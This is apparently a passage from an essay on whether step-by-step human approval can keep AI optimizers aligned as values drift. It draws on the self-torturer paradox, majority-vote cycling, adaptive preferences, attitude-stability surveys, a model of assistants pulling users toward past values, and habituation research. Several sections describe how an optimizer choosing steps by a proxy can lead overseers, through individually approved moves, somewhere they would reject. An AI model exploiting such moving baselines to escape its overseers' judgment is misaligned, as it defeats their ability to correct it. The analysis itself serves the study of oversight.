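Their other objection is that if the 251st step is a bad bargain, it should also be bad as a single choice for anyone in the same condition. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose back hurts as much as the device would at some high setting. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will worsen the pain by an amount he can't feel, and he knows that no further offer will follow. It seems absurd to say that he must refuse. A defender of the hidden loss can answer that he should refuse if avoiding the extra pain really is worth more than $100,000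 to him, and that refusing seems absurd only because we doubt that it is worth that much.

### Choosing where to stop

Quinn argued that the self-torturer should pick an acceptable stopping point and keep to it. Andreou's *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains why this conflicts with the standard theory, under which a person must not give up something he would prefer, all things considered. Whatever setting he has chosen, the self-torturer would rather stop one setting higher, and he still can. To keep to his plan, he must turn down $10,000 that he could apparently take without harm. White's *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015) examines the same approach and considers when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

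Tenenbaum and Raffman argue instead that most human projects are vague, in that no particular moment completes them. A person writing a book could skip almost any single hour of work and still finish it, but she can't skip all of them. Similarly, they hold that the self-torturer may turn the dial in any isolated choice but must stop somewhere before the last setting. They give the example of a self-torturer with amnesia, who believes at each stage that his pain comes from an accident and expects no further offers. He seems reasonable each time he accepts, while the man who remembers the earlier stages and ends in agony does not.

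An overseer who sees only the current version of a system and the proposed next one may judge every comparison sensibly and still approve a series of changes that ends in disaster. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, she needs to know how many steps came before and how many are likely to follow, and she may have to refuse a step that she would rightly have accepted on its own. On Quinn's view, people would also have to decide before the first step how far to go in total, and later approvals could not extend that limit.

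Neither view has won general agreement. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their case fails for the self-torturer and does not extend to most vague projects. The sorites is the old paradox in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that human aims are graded, not vague. A writer wants a better book rather than a worse one, not just a book that is roughly adequate. If so, gains and losses can be added up as in the table. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each move up may satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that in some cases he still ought not to make it.

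A stopping point chosen in advance also has a drawback, since people choose it when they know least. On her first day, the woman with the assistant might have allowed it 60 decisions a week. By the time it makes 60, she may have learned that it books travel better than she expected, which is a good reason to allow more. But she could find an equally plausible reason at 65 and again at 70. To keep her limit from becoming another moving baseline, she would have to decide beforehand what kind of discovery would justify changing it.

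### Judgments that go round in a circle

The self-torturer at least knows that the last setting is worse than the first. A person's judgments about small steps can also fail to fit any overall ranking, even if each judgment is clear and each step is noticeable.

Suppose the woman's life varies in two ways. Let a be how much busier she is than on her first day, and b how much more company she has, with negative numbers for less. When she is busy, she wants more company. When she has a lot of company, she wants less work. When she has too little work, she feels idle among other people and wants time alone, and when she is alone she wants more work. So at the point (a, b) she approves of moves in the direction (−b, a), which is at a right angle to the line from her starting point to (a, b). No ranking of lives could produce these judgments, because her life would then improve at every step around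 a circle and yet end up exactly as it began.

Now let an optimizer propose steps in that direction, each a tenth as long as her present distance d from the start. By Pythagoras, the new distance is

√(d² + (d/10)²) = d × √1.01

The distance grows by only half a percent per step. After 100 steps it is about 1.6 times as large, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large, even though she approved every step.

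The growth is so fast because each step is a fraction of her current distance from the start. If she began at a distance of 1 and every step had a length of 0.1, she would be only 3.3 from the start after 1,000 steps. Finer steps also slow the drift, but they don't stop it. With steps of a tenth of the distance, she goes around the circle once in about 63 steps and ends up 37% further out. With steps of a hundredth, one trip takes about 628 steps and she ends up 3% further out.

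Comparing her life with an earlier one does not always help her. After one trip around the circle, she is back at about the same angle but further out. She favours moves around the circle but has no view about moves straight outwards, so she can't judge whether this life is better than the earlier one. She could refuse the change only because it takes her too far from the start. A fixed limit on distance works here because it doesn't require that judgment.

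The example is artificial, and a person's judgments may rarely circle so neatly. Groups that decide by majority vote circle much more readily.

### When a majority approves

Suppose three people have €100 each. Someone proposes giving the first two €1 each and taking €3 from the third, and the proposal passes by two votes to one. The next proposal takes €3 from the first person and gives €1 to each of the others, and the one after that does the same to the second person. Both pass by two votes to one. Everyone is now €1 poorer, and if the cycle repeats, each person has €10 after 270 votes. A majority approved every step, but all three people would reject the result if they compared it with the start.

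Political scientists have proved that such paths are common. They often represent policies as points in a space, where each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that if policies vary in two or more dimensions and every policy loses to some other, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. The second condition almost always holds. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences. The votes can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative. Norman Schofield's 1978 work showed that when enough separate matters are open at once, majority votes can lead almost anywhere through small moves, as with the three people's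 money. Whoever chooses the proposals and their order can then largely determine the result, even if voters can refuse any proposal.

Other results show that majorities often stay near the centre. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) again uses voters with ideal points. A median line is one with no more than half of those points on either side. If all the median lines crossed at one point, that point would beat every other. Usually they nearly do, and the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches them all, measures how far they miss. A small yolk means the voters have something close to a common centre.

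This geometry limits how fast the policy can drift. A proposal passes only if the median line at right angles to the move lies beyond the move's halfway point, and every median line passes within the yolk's radius, r, of its centre. A move of length s can therefore raise the square of the distance from the centre by at most 2rs. If r is 1 and each vote moves the policy by 0.1, voters who start at the centre need at least 500 votes to get 10 away and at least 2,000 to get 20 away, compared with 100 and 200 in a straight line. Once a policy is well outside the yolk, voters reject nearly every move that does not go sideways or inwards.

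The three people with €100 have no such centre because none of them has an ideal point: each wants as much money as possible and doesn't mind who pays for it. Majority approval is therefore a better safeguard when voters have moderate, overlapping aims than when a proposal can always please two people at the expense of a third. The bound also assumes that voters know their ideal points and that these stay fixed, which is least likely on questions where people have no settled judgment.

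The result also depends on what the proposer wants. In 1977 Gerald Kramer studied two parties that compete repeatedly, where the party out of office offers whatever platform would win the most votes against the present policy. He proved that the winning platforms move towards a central region. A proposer who wants the largest possible majority therefore tends to move towards the centre. An optimizer that needs only a bare majority, and otherwise chooses whatever raises a proxy, has no such tendency.

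Feld and colleagues point out that voting procedures can supply a fixed baseline. In the British and American parliamentary tradition, the status quo is normally voted on last. The winner of the earlier rounds must then beat it directly, so a long chain of votes can't end in something a majority likes less than the starting point. The three people would have stopped at the second proposal, which leaves two of them with €98 instead of €100. If the whole list of proposals is public before voting begins, voters can also look ahead and refuse a step that benefits them now but leads to a worse result later. An overseer of an AI system can seldom do this, because the later proposals don't exist yet.

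### Tastes that follow the steps

The three people's wishes stay the same throughout the voting, but the woman's tastes are likely to change over the forty months, partly because of what the assistant does. Her approval might then seem to mean nothing, since she is a slightly different person each time she judges.

Since 1971, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has studied when a series of approved changes amounts to progress. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he calls tastes adaptive if people come to value their present situation more highly than they would from elsewhere. Someone with adaptive tastes who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there and getting used to it. A restless person has the opposite tastes and always prefers the city she isn't in, so she would approve of moving back and forth forever and pay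 a removal firm each time.

Von Weizsäcker proves that if tastes are adaptive, a chain of approved changes never returns to a state it has left. The proof requires further conditions, chiefly that preferences have no sudden jumps, that people always want more of the goods, and that any two tastes rank options in a sufficiently regular way. Without these conditions, even adaptive tastes can lead from A to B to C and back to A. The proof is short if one scale can measure well-being under different tastes and every state is worth most to a person who is used to it. Each approved change then raises her well-being, and getting used to the new state never lowers it, so her well-being never falls back to its starting level.

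He also proves a converse. If approved changes never lead back to an earlier state, and people's long-run choices don't depend on the tastes they started with, then a fixed ranking underlies their changing tastes. A chain of approved changes leads from one state to another exactly when the second ranks higher. This ranking is something like the fixed true worth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, so it restores the argument that a series of approved steps must end above its start.

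But the ranking reflects what people choose after they have got used to things. Suppose a state x is worth

x − (x − q)²

to the woman, where q is the state she is used to. Starting from 0, she refuses a jump to 2, because it is worth 2 − 4 = −2 to her and staying is worth 0. A step to 0.5 is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so she accepts it. Once she is used to 0.5, she accepts a step to 1 for the same reason, and after four steps she is at 2. Asked there whether she would like to go back to 0, she refuses again. Her dislike of change works like a squared penalty with a moving baseline, since it limits every step but not their sum.

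Von Weizsäcker sees this mostly as a strength, because entrepreneurs introduce products that most people would have voted against but later wouldn't want to lose. He assumes that people who know their tastes will change would still choose a series of improvements over standing still. That is easy to accept when the improvements are rises in income, but harder when the series leads somewhere that would have horrified the woman on her first day. The theorem doesn't settle whether to trust her earlier or later judgment. It also covers only tastes shaped by a person's own past consumption, while the assistant influences which friends she sees and what she hears from them.

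Her refusals do help, because an optimizer that needs her approval can move no faster than her tastes change. For example, if it proposes the step from 0.5 to 1 while she is still used to 0, moving to 1 is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to her and staying at 0.5 is worth 0.25, so she says no.

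## How fast do human values settle on something new?

Most changes in the world need nobody's approval, so the world and people's judgments each move at their own speed. Suppose the edge of the settled region lies at a distance R₀ from the present state of the world and moves outwards by v each year, where v is the settling speed. The world moves in the same direction by u each year. After t years the edge is at R₀ + vt and the world is at ut, so the world crosses the edge after

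t = R₀ / (u − v)

years. If u is no greater than v, it never does.

Suppose R₀ is 10 and v is 1. If the world moves at u = 3, it leaves the settled region after 10/2 = 5 years. If it moves at u = 1.5, it leaves after 10/0.5 = 20 years. Halving the world's speed gives people four times as long because the time depends on the difference between the two speeds, which falls from 2 to 0.5. The units are illustrative because nobody has a scale for how unfamiliar a situation is. The formula can show how the quantities interact, but it can't predict a date.

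The formula also assumes constant speeds. Suppose the world starts at only 0.5 a year, half the settling speed, but its speed doubles every five years. After t years it has moved about 3.6 × (2^(t/5) − 1). The edge pulls away from the world for the first five years. Then the world starts to gain, and it crosses the edge after just under fifteen years, when both are about 25 from the start. If the settling speed v were 2, the crossing would come about four years later, and if v were 10, it would come after about 33 years. A drift that keeps doubling eventually crosses the edge at any constant settling speed. No real drift can double forever, so the outcome depends on whether it levels off before it reaches the edge.

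### Do adults change their minds?

How fast values settle depends partly on how readily people permanently change their views. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting changes in the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of US adults three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They used 183 questions on subjects such as politics, religion, race, gender roles and social habits. If a person's view really changes between the first two interviews, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If the person only wavers around a fixed opinion, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

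One question was whether a woman pregnant because of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had merely wavered, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview. But 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey count about 18 lasting changes, less than 1% of the sample. Their count is on the low side. If everyone whose view had really changed kept the new answer, and only the others split evenly, the number would be about 37, or 1.6%.

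Answers to 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%, showed no sign of lasting change. On most questions, less than 1% of the sample changed their views for good, and on none did more than 5%. Even if the other way of counting doubles these figures, very few people made a lasting change. Where age made a difference, the people who changed were usually young. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, there was no sign of lasting change after the age of 30.

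Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed the same questions with a different statistical method. They tested each question separately in each of the three groups of interviewees, which gave 536 cases. Fixed opinions with temporary fluctuations explained the answers better in 71% of cases and lasting change did in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Among the questions that all three groups answered, fixed opinions were the better explanation in every group for 69. Lasting change was the better explanation in every group for only three, which were about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars. These are habits and possessions more than judgments.

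Adults do change over longer periods. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) examined 428 attitudes, values and similar measures in six long-running surveys from five countries and found that people make small but lasting changes throughout their lives. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, put the average change in Lersch's data at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that rate, a person would need about 140 years to move by one standard deviation. The same paper analyzed 609 questions from seven surveys and found that change during the survey years accounted for less than 10% of the systematic variation in people's answers, on average.

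In this research, people's opinions can be fixed while the question itself stays unsettled. For example, two people who hold opposite views on abortion from the age of 18 until they die both count as having fixed opinions. The surveys also mostly cover old subjects, on which adults have had time to form a view. When a practice is new, many people have no opinion to defend. Edelmann and colleagues mention vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic as a subject on which people may have updated their views more readily.

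Views on gay rights were the clearest exception to the general stability, with lasting change on all six questions. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to the prominence of the subject, which politicians, the media and campaigners kept in front of the public. They add that prominence is scarce by definition, so only a few views can change this fast at a time. If the world changes in many ways at once, the public can't give every new question the attention that gay marriage received.

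### Waiting for the next generation

If adults rarely change their minds, public opinion changes mainly because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Suppose everyone lives for sixty years after turning 18 and never changes their opinion, so that one sixtieth of the adult population is replaced each year. If 20% of every older generation accepts some practice and 80% of every new one does, acceptance rises by a sixtieth of the 60-point gap, or one point a year, reaching 50% after thirty years and 80% after sixty. Even if all the old rejected the practice and all the young accepted it, acceptance would rise by only about 1.7 points a year.

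The arithmetic gives a rough test of whether people changed their minds. According to Gallup figures reported by Fortune (2026), the share of US adults who thought same-sex marriage should be legal rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. That is about 1.7 points a year, which generational replacement alone could produce only if the generations disagreed completely. They didn't, so many adults must have changed their minds, as the repeated interviews also suggest. Support for legalising marijuana also grew a great deal in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey found that it did so mostly through replacement.

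### Three histories of acceptance

Some new practices do become settled. In 1972 more than 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. The change took about one generation, even though most people already opposed such a law at the start.

Support for same-sex marriage has slipped after seeming to follow the same course. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults favoured it, six points below the peak of 2022 and 2023. The share who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in each of the next three years and 62% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Gallup puts this question to about 750 people, with a margin of error of five points either way, so a dip of two points means little. A fall of nine points, with four lower polls in a row, is harder to put down to chance.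 Of the three tests for settled judgment, same-sex marriage now does badly on stability and never did especially well on agreement.

Acceptance of some older practices has also fallen. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) reports that moral acceptance of birth control fell from 92% in 2022 to 83% in 2026, and acceptance of having a baby outside marriage from 70% to 58%. A large majority still accepts birth control, but the settled region can apparently shrink, which makes v negative. If the region in the earlier example shrank by half a unit a year while the world moved 1.5 units a year, the world would leave it after 5 years instead of 20.

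Opinion on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, settled much faster. The first child conceived this way was born in England in 1978, amid moral and medical controversy (Kiefer, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*). Three years later, 77% of Australians approved of IVF for infertile married couples, and by 2001, 86% did, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Approval of public funding through Medicare rose from 70% to 79% over nearly the same period. In May 2024, 82% of US adults called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*.

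IVF usually produces more embryos than a couple needs. In the same poll, 49% of adults thought it acceptable to destroy the extra frozen embryos, while 43% disagreed. So 46 years after the first birth, most people accept the purpose of IVF, but the public is still divided over destroying the embryos left over.

The difference probably arises because IVF helps infertile couples have a child, which nearly everyone already thought was good, so people only had to extend a judgment they held. Whether destroying embryos is acceptable depends on when human life begins to matter, and people disagreed about that long before IVF. If this explanation is right, the settled region grows quickly to include new ways of getting familiar goods but hardly grows where people have long disagreed. An optimizer that chooses its direction by a proxy will not necessarily favor the directions in which the region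 grows quickly.

Polls also don't show why people came to accept a practice. According to an article in The Conversation, public reactions to assisted reproduction became more subdued as the techniques grew more powerful. People may have reached a judgment about the techniques or simply got used to them.

### Telling a change of mind from a wobble

A poll can show the same level of support in two different years even though individual respondents changed their answers, and a person can change her answer without changing her view. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people's answers change by asking them which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including the years of life they stood to gain, their number of dependent children, their time on the waiting list and their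 record of violent crime.

Each session had 60 such pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patient positions shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, out of 1,410 who took part. The sessions were spread over up to two weeks.

On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient and least consistent when some features favoured each patient. People who weighed more features were less consistent, and the same was true, to a smaller degree, of people who took longer to choose. The changes were therefore not purely random, since they were more common when the choice was hard.

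Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked how well the models from different sessions agreed. They then split people at the midpoint on both measures.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Model of the person's choices | People |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 |

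People who gave steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on and gave more weight to whichever mattered most to them. The 55 people with unsteady answers but steady models kept weighing many features in much the same way, so their answers probably varied because the cases were close. The 153 people in the last row kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

Neither measure can separate a change of mind from noise. Someone who picks patient A every time in the first week and patient B every time in the second gives their more frequent answer about half the time, as does someone who tosses a coin. Similarly, erratic answers produce a different model in each session even if the person's values stay the same. Even a clear trend is ambiguous, because the people who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired.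 Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these cases and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

This uncertainty affects any AI system that learns from such choices. For the 153 people with unsteady answers and shifting models, the error rate of one standard method was 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group. The errors also grew with time since training in three of the four cases the researchers tested. To correct this, a designer has to know whether to follow the later answers or ignore them.

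Two weeks is too short for much real moral change, and the participants were not doctors and knew that the patients were imaginary. But the longer surveys contain a similar amount of noise. On the abortion question above, 11% of people switched between the first two interviews, but the third interview gave evidence of lasting change for only a small share of them. Researchers needed at least three interviews over four years to learn this. In the example where the world leaves the settled region after five years, they would learn how fast opinion was settling only shortly before the world left that region.

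### Assistants that pull people towards their past

The race formula assumes that people settle on new values without help or hindrance. An AI assistant that adapts to its user could change how fast she settles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, presents a mathematical model of this effect. In the model, conditions in the world determine which values would serve people best, and these best-fitting values move as the world changes. At every step, each person learns from experience and closes a fraction w of the gap between her values and the best-fitting ones. Her assistant updates its picture of her values towards her present ones by a fraction λ at every step. It also pulls her values towards that picture by a fraction α.

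If the best-fitting values move steadily at speed u, a person who follows them ends up behind by a constant distance of

u × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Without any influence from the assistant, α is 0 and the lag is u/w. At the simulations' default settings (u = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.04. An assistant with α = 0.1 doubles it to 0.08, and one with α = 0.4 raises it to 0.2. The assistant's picture of her is a kind of moving baseline, but it trails behind her, so it pulls her back towards her earlier values.

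She would have little reason to notice, because the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them is u/λ, or 0.02, however strongly the assistant influences her. The assistant still seems to know her well, and people in the model use an assistant as long as it seems to know them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They also simulated sudden changes in the best-fitting values for 1,000 people with assistants. After an extreme shock, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new best-fitting values and kept using its assistants. A higher λ shortened the recovery, because the assistant's picture of each person was more up to date.

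When the world moves at a constant speed, the gap keeps growing in the race formula. In this model it stops growing, because people learn faster the further behind they are. If the speed keeps doubling, the gap keeps doubling in both. Which is more accurate depends on whether people settle new questions faster under pressure. The history of gay rights suggests that they can, at least for one prominent question at a time.

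Tomašev and colleagues used no human data, and their target rests on a strong assumption, that each state of the world has a set of values that fits it best. Steiner would say that no such set exists in very unfamiliar conditions. Tomašev and colleagues measure fit by how well people get on in their society, but they acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes a moral duty, so a person who lags behind may be right to do so.

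AI systems may also make people's views change faster. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. An argument tailored to one person can apparently change beliefs that seldom change over years of ordinary life, so rates of change measured between 2006 and 2014 may not hold for people who talk to such systems every day. The direction of the change would then depend partly on who builds the systems.

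### How fast is the world moving?

Researchers can measure AI capabilities more easily than changes in the world. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) rated software tasks by how long they take skilled people. It estimated that the length of task the best AI systems complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. Doubling every seven months for five years would multiply that length by about 380. If u grew at that rate, no plausible settling speed could keep up for long.

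But a system that can do a task changes nothing until people use it, and they use it first where it fits what they already do. A US survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, up from about 45% a year earlier. That is unusually fast. Three years after the first mass-market personal computer, about 20% of people used one, and three years after the internet opened to commercial traffic, about 30% used it. Yet workers in the same survey used generative AI for less than 6% of their working hours.

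Effects on people's lives can take even longer to appear. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 1% on either. Their data end in 2024, so they don't cover the effects of more capable systems released since.

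Even how much people use AI is only a loose guide to u. Asking a chatbot to shorten an email stays within settled human judgment, however often someone does it, but letting a system decide whom one meets is much closer to the limits of that judgment, even if few people do it. A proper measure of u would count the decisions people face on which they have no shared and lasting view, and no survey does this.

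Slow adoption protects people only if it limits how fast the world changes. A fixed delay just postpones the problem. In the earlier example, where the world's speed doubles every five years, a world that followed AI capability with a ten-year delay would leave the settled region after about 27 years instead of 15. But adoption might also cap the speed itself, for example because people, firms and courts can absorb only so much change a year. If that cap is at or below the settling speed, the world gets no closer to the edge of the settled region once the cap applies.

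### Catching up after release

People have often worked out what to think of a technology only after they had it. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra argue that technology changes morality by, among other things, giving people new options and changing the drawbacks of old ones. On this view, people can hardly judge an option in advance, because they learn what they think of it by living with it.

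Institutions can supply a workable rule well before everyone agrees on the reasons for it, as happened with the mechanical ventilator. After a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, hospitals began to use machines that could keep patients breathing for long periods, including some whose brains had permanently stopped working. Doctors, families and courts did not agree on whether such a patient was alive. A Harvard committee proposed criteria for brain death in 1968, and in 1981 a model law proposed a similar standard, which most US states adopted. Some families and scholars still reject the standard, but hospitals no longer have to decide each case from scratch.

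David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this late correction is risky. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Suppose a technology's effects take ten years to become clear and people come to depend on it after twenty. They then have ten years to act on what they know while change is still easy. If they come to depend on it after eight, changing it is already hard by the time they know its effects.

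People who expect institutions to catch up can point out that Collingridge's dilemma also applied to cars, pesticides and nuclear power, and that societies eventually regulated all three, though with some harm along the way. They can add that many uses of AI resemble IVF more than embryo destruction, because they offer a new way to get something people already want. Cheaper diagnosis of a disease, for example, needs no new moral judgment.

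The opposing view is that the margin is now shorter than a generation. The ventilator raised one main question, and about thirty years passed between the machine and the model law. Interracial marriage took about as long. A technology that spreads in three years and raises questions about work, friendship, education and medicine together leaves far less time for each, and public attention is too limited for people to work through them all as fast as they did gay marriage. People could also slow the technology down, which would lower u instead of raising v. If neither speed changes, the optimistic view depends on most of the new questions being easy, and an optimizer that picks its steps by a proxy doesn't ensure that.

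## Do people reach a judgment, or only get used to the change?

The race between the world and the settled region assumes that people who come to accept something new have judged it. Some of them may only show habituation, which means they stop objecting to a change because they are used to it, without having judged it. After forty months, the woman with the assistant might say she is content. She might say the same a year later, and her friends with similar assistants might agree. Her view would then be definite, stable and largely shared, so it would count as settled. But if she would have become equally content with any other life she reached by small steps, her contentment is no evidence that this one is good.

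If people accepted whatever they had lived with for two years, polls would show the settled region growing as fast as the world changes, in whatever direction an optimizer pushes it. A moving baseline depends on people noticing a bad direction and correcting it, which they can't do if they get used to everything. So it matters how closely acceptance follows exposure.

### A jar of pennies

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested whether observers accept misconduct more readily when it grows slowly. In their first study, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount of money inside. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved. One time in ten, the computer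 checked the estimate and took $5 from anyone who had approved it if it was outside that range.

The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and passed the 10% limit in the fourth. From the eleventh round on, both groups saw the same estimates of about $14. Over those last six rounds, people who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of the estimates and people who had seen the jump approved 24%. In the eleventh round alone, the figures were 26% and 3%. But approval also rose among the people who had seen the jump, reaching 37% by the last round. They may have got used to the inflated figures or begun to doubt what they saw.

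Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and risked an average loss of 50 cents, so even someone who knew it was false had a small financial reason to approve it. A second study measured beliefs by asking 74 people, after twelve rounds, to estimate the money themselves and paying them for accuracy. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after the slow rise and $10.23 after the jump. The slow rise had therefore moved people's beliefs by about a dollar, although many of them had just approved estimates four dollars too high.

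Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record where the data for their joint papers came from, he reports that he took part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result. He also says he never had the raw data for any of the paper's four studies. The design is still a good way to look for habituation, but the published results are weak evidence.

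Experiments disagree on whether small steps make people more likely to act dishonestly themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues found that people cheat more readily when the stakes are small and the cheating is easy to excuse. The researchers conclude that gradual change makes serious cheating easier to justify. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports the opposite from four experiments on bribery. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* describes one of them, in which 86 students played the head of a construction company. Some could first invite an official to a banquet and only later offer him a private holiday, while others could offer the holiday at once. The odds of offering it were 4.82 times as high in the second group. For example,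 if 20% of the first group had offered the holiday, about 55% of the second group would have done so.

These experiments concern people who act, whereas the woman mostly approves what an optimizer does. The auditors in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* are closer to her position because they evaluated executives' decisions to misreport earnings. Their evaluations did not depend on whether smaller misstatements had come first. So there is little evidence that slow change by itself lulls observers.

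### Standards that follow recent cases

There is better evidence that people judge each case by comparing it with those they have seen lately. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 trials, they made blue dots rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' judgments did not change. The effect persisted when students were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were told to be consistent, with or without payment for doing so. It was the same whether blue dots became rarer gradually or suddenly.

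Levari and colleagues found the same shift with 800 computer-generated faces. Participants began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening ones grew rare. The shift appeared again when participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

In these cases people became stricter as bad examples became rarer. Habituation would require the reverse, with people becoming more lenient as bad examples became more common. One of the seven studies tested the reverse, but with colored dots. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, participants called fewer of the borderline dots blue. If ethical judgment works the same way, people who see many objectionable things will stop objecting to the milder ones. The study of research proposals didn't test this, because it only made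 bad cases rarer.

One explanation is that people judge how severe a case is partly by where it lies between the mildest and the most severe recent cases, and partly by its rank among them. Suppose someone averages these two positions, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and objects if the result is above 0.5. If recent cases are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in severity, she objects to a case of 60. Now suppose nine in ten recent cases lie above 50. A case of 60 is still 0.6 of the way up the range, but it is more severe than only 28% of recent cases. The average is 0.44, so she accepts it, even though no one has argued with her view of what counts as severe.

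Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that the effect has limits. In 2022, Levari found that it shrank or vanished if the rarer kind of case also became more extreme. The averaging rule gives the same result. When nine in ten recent cases lie below 50, a case of 40 scores 0.56 and draws an objection if the most severe cases reach 100, but it scores 0.49 and passes if they reach 150. By the same reasoning, people surrounded by severe cases might keep their old standard if they regularly saw some very mild ones, such as examples of how things were at the start.

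Albrecht and Spektor also cite experiments in which people's standards shifted for women's body size but not for men's, which suggests that what people already believe affects whether the shift occurs. The direction can also reverse. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people searching pictures for a target usually miss more targets as these become rarer. A small neural network that Albrecht and Spektor trained to sort stimuli into two categories made the same kind of error, recognising only 61% of one category's members when that category became rare. A network that simple is weak evidence about today's language models, but an AI overseer need not share people's biases and could have opposite ones.

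### Fish and weather

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a slower version of this in a short 1995 essay. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as the baseline. The stocks shrink before the next generation begins, so that generation starts from a lower baseline. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome. He offered it as a diagnosis and had not measured it.

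In a 2005 study, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Asked what had once been abundant and was now depleted, old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites as young fishers did. Some old fishers had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common. Old people may exaggerate their best catches, but the stocks had fallen steeply. The young fishers had never seen what the old ones had, so they had no loss to get used to. In this case the old baseline disappears as people retire and die, without anyone having to change their mind.

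People's baseline for normal weather can shift quickly within a single lifetime. In a 2019 study, Frances Moore and colleagues compared local temperatures in the United States with more than two billion Twitter posts. People posted about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the time of year, but the posts soon declined if the same unusual temperatures returned each year. The researchers estimated that people base their idea of normal weather on what they experienced two to eight years earlier.

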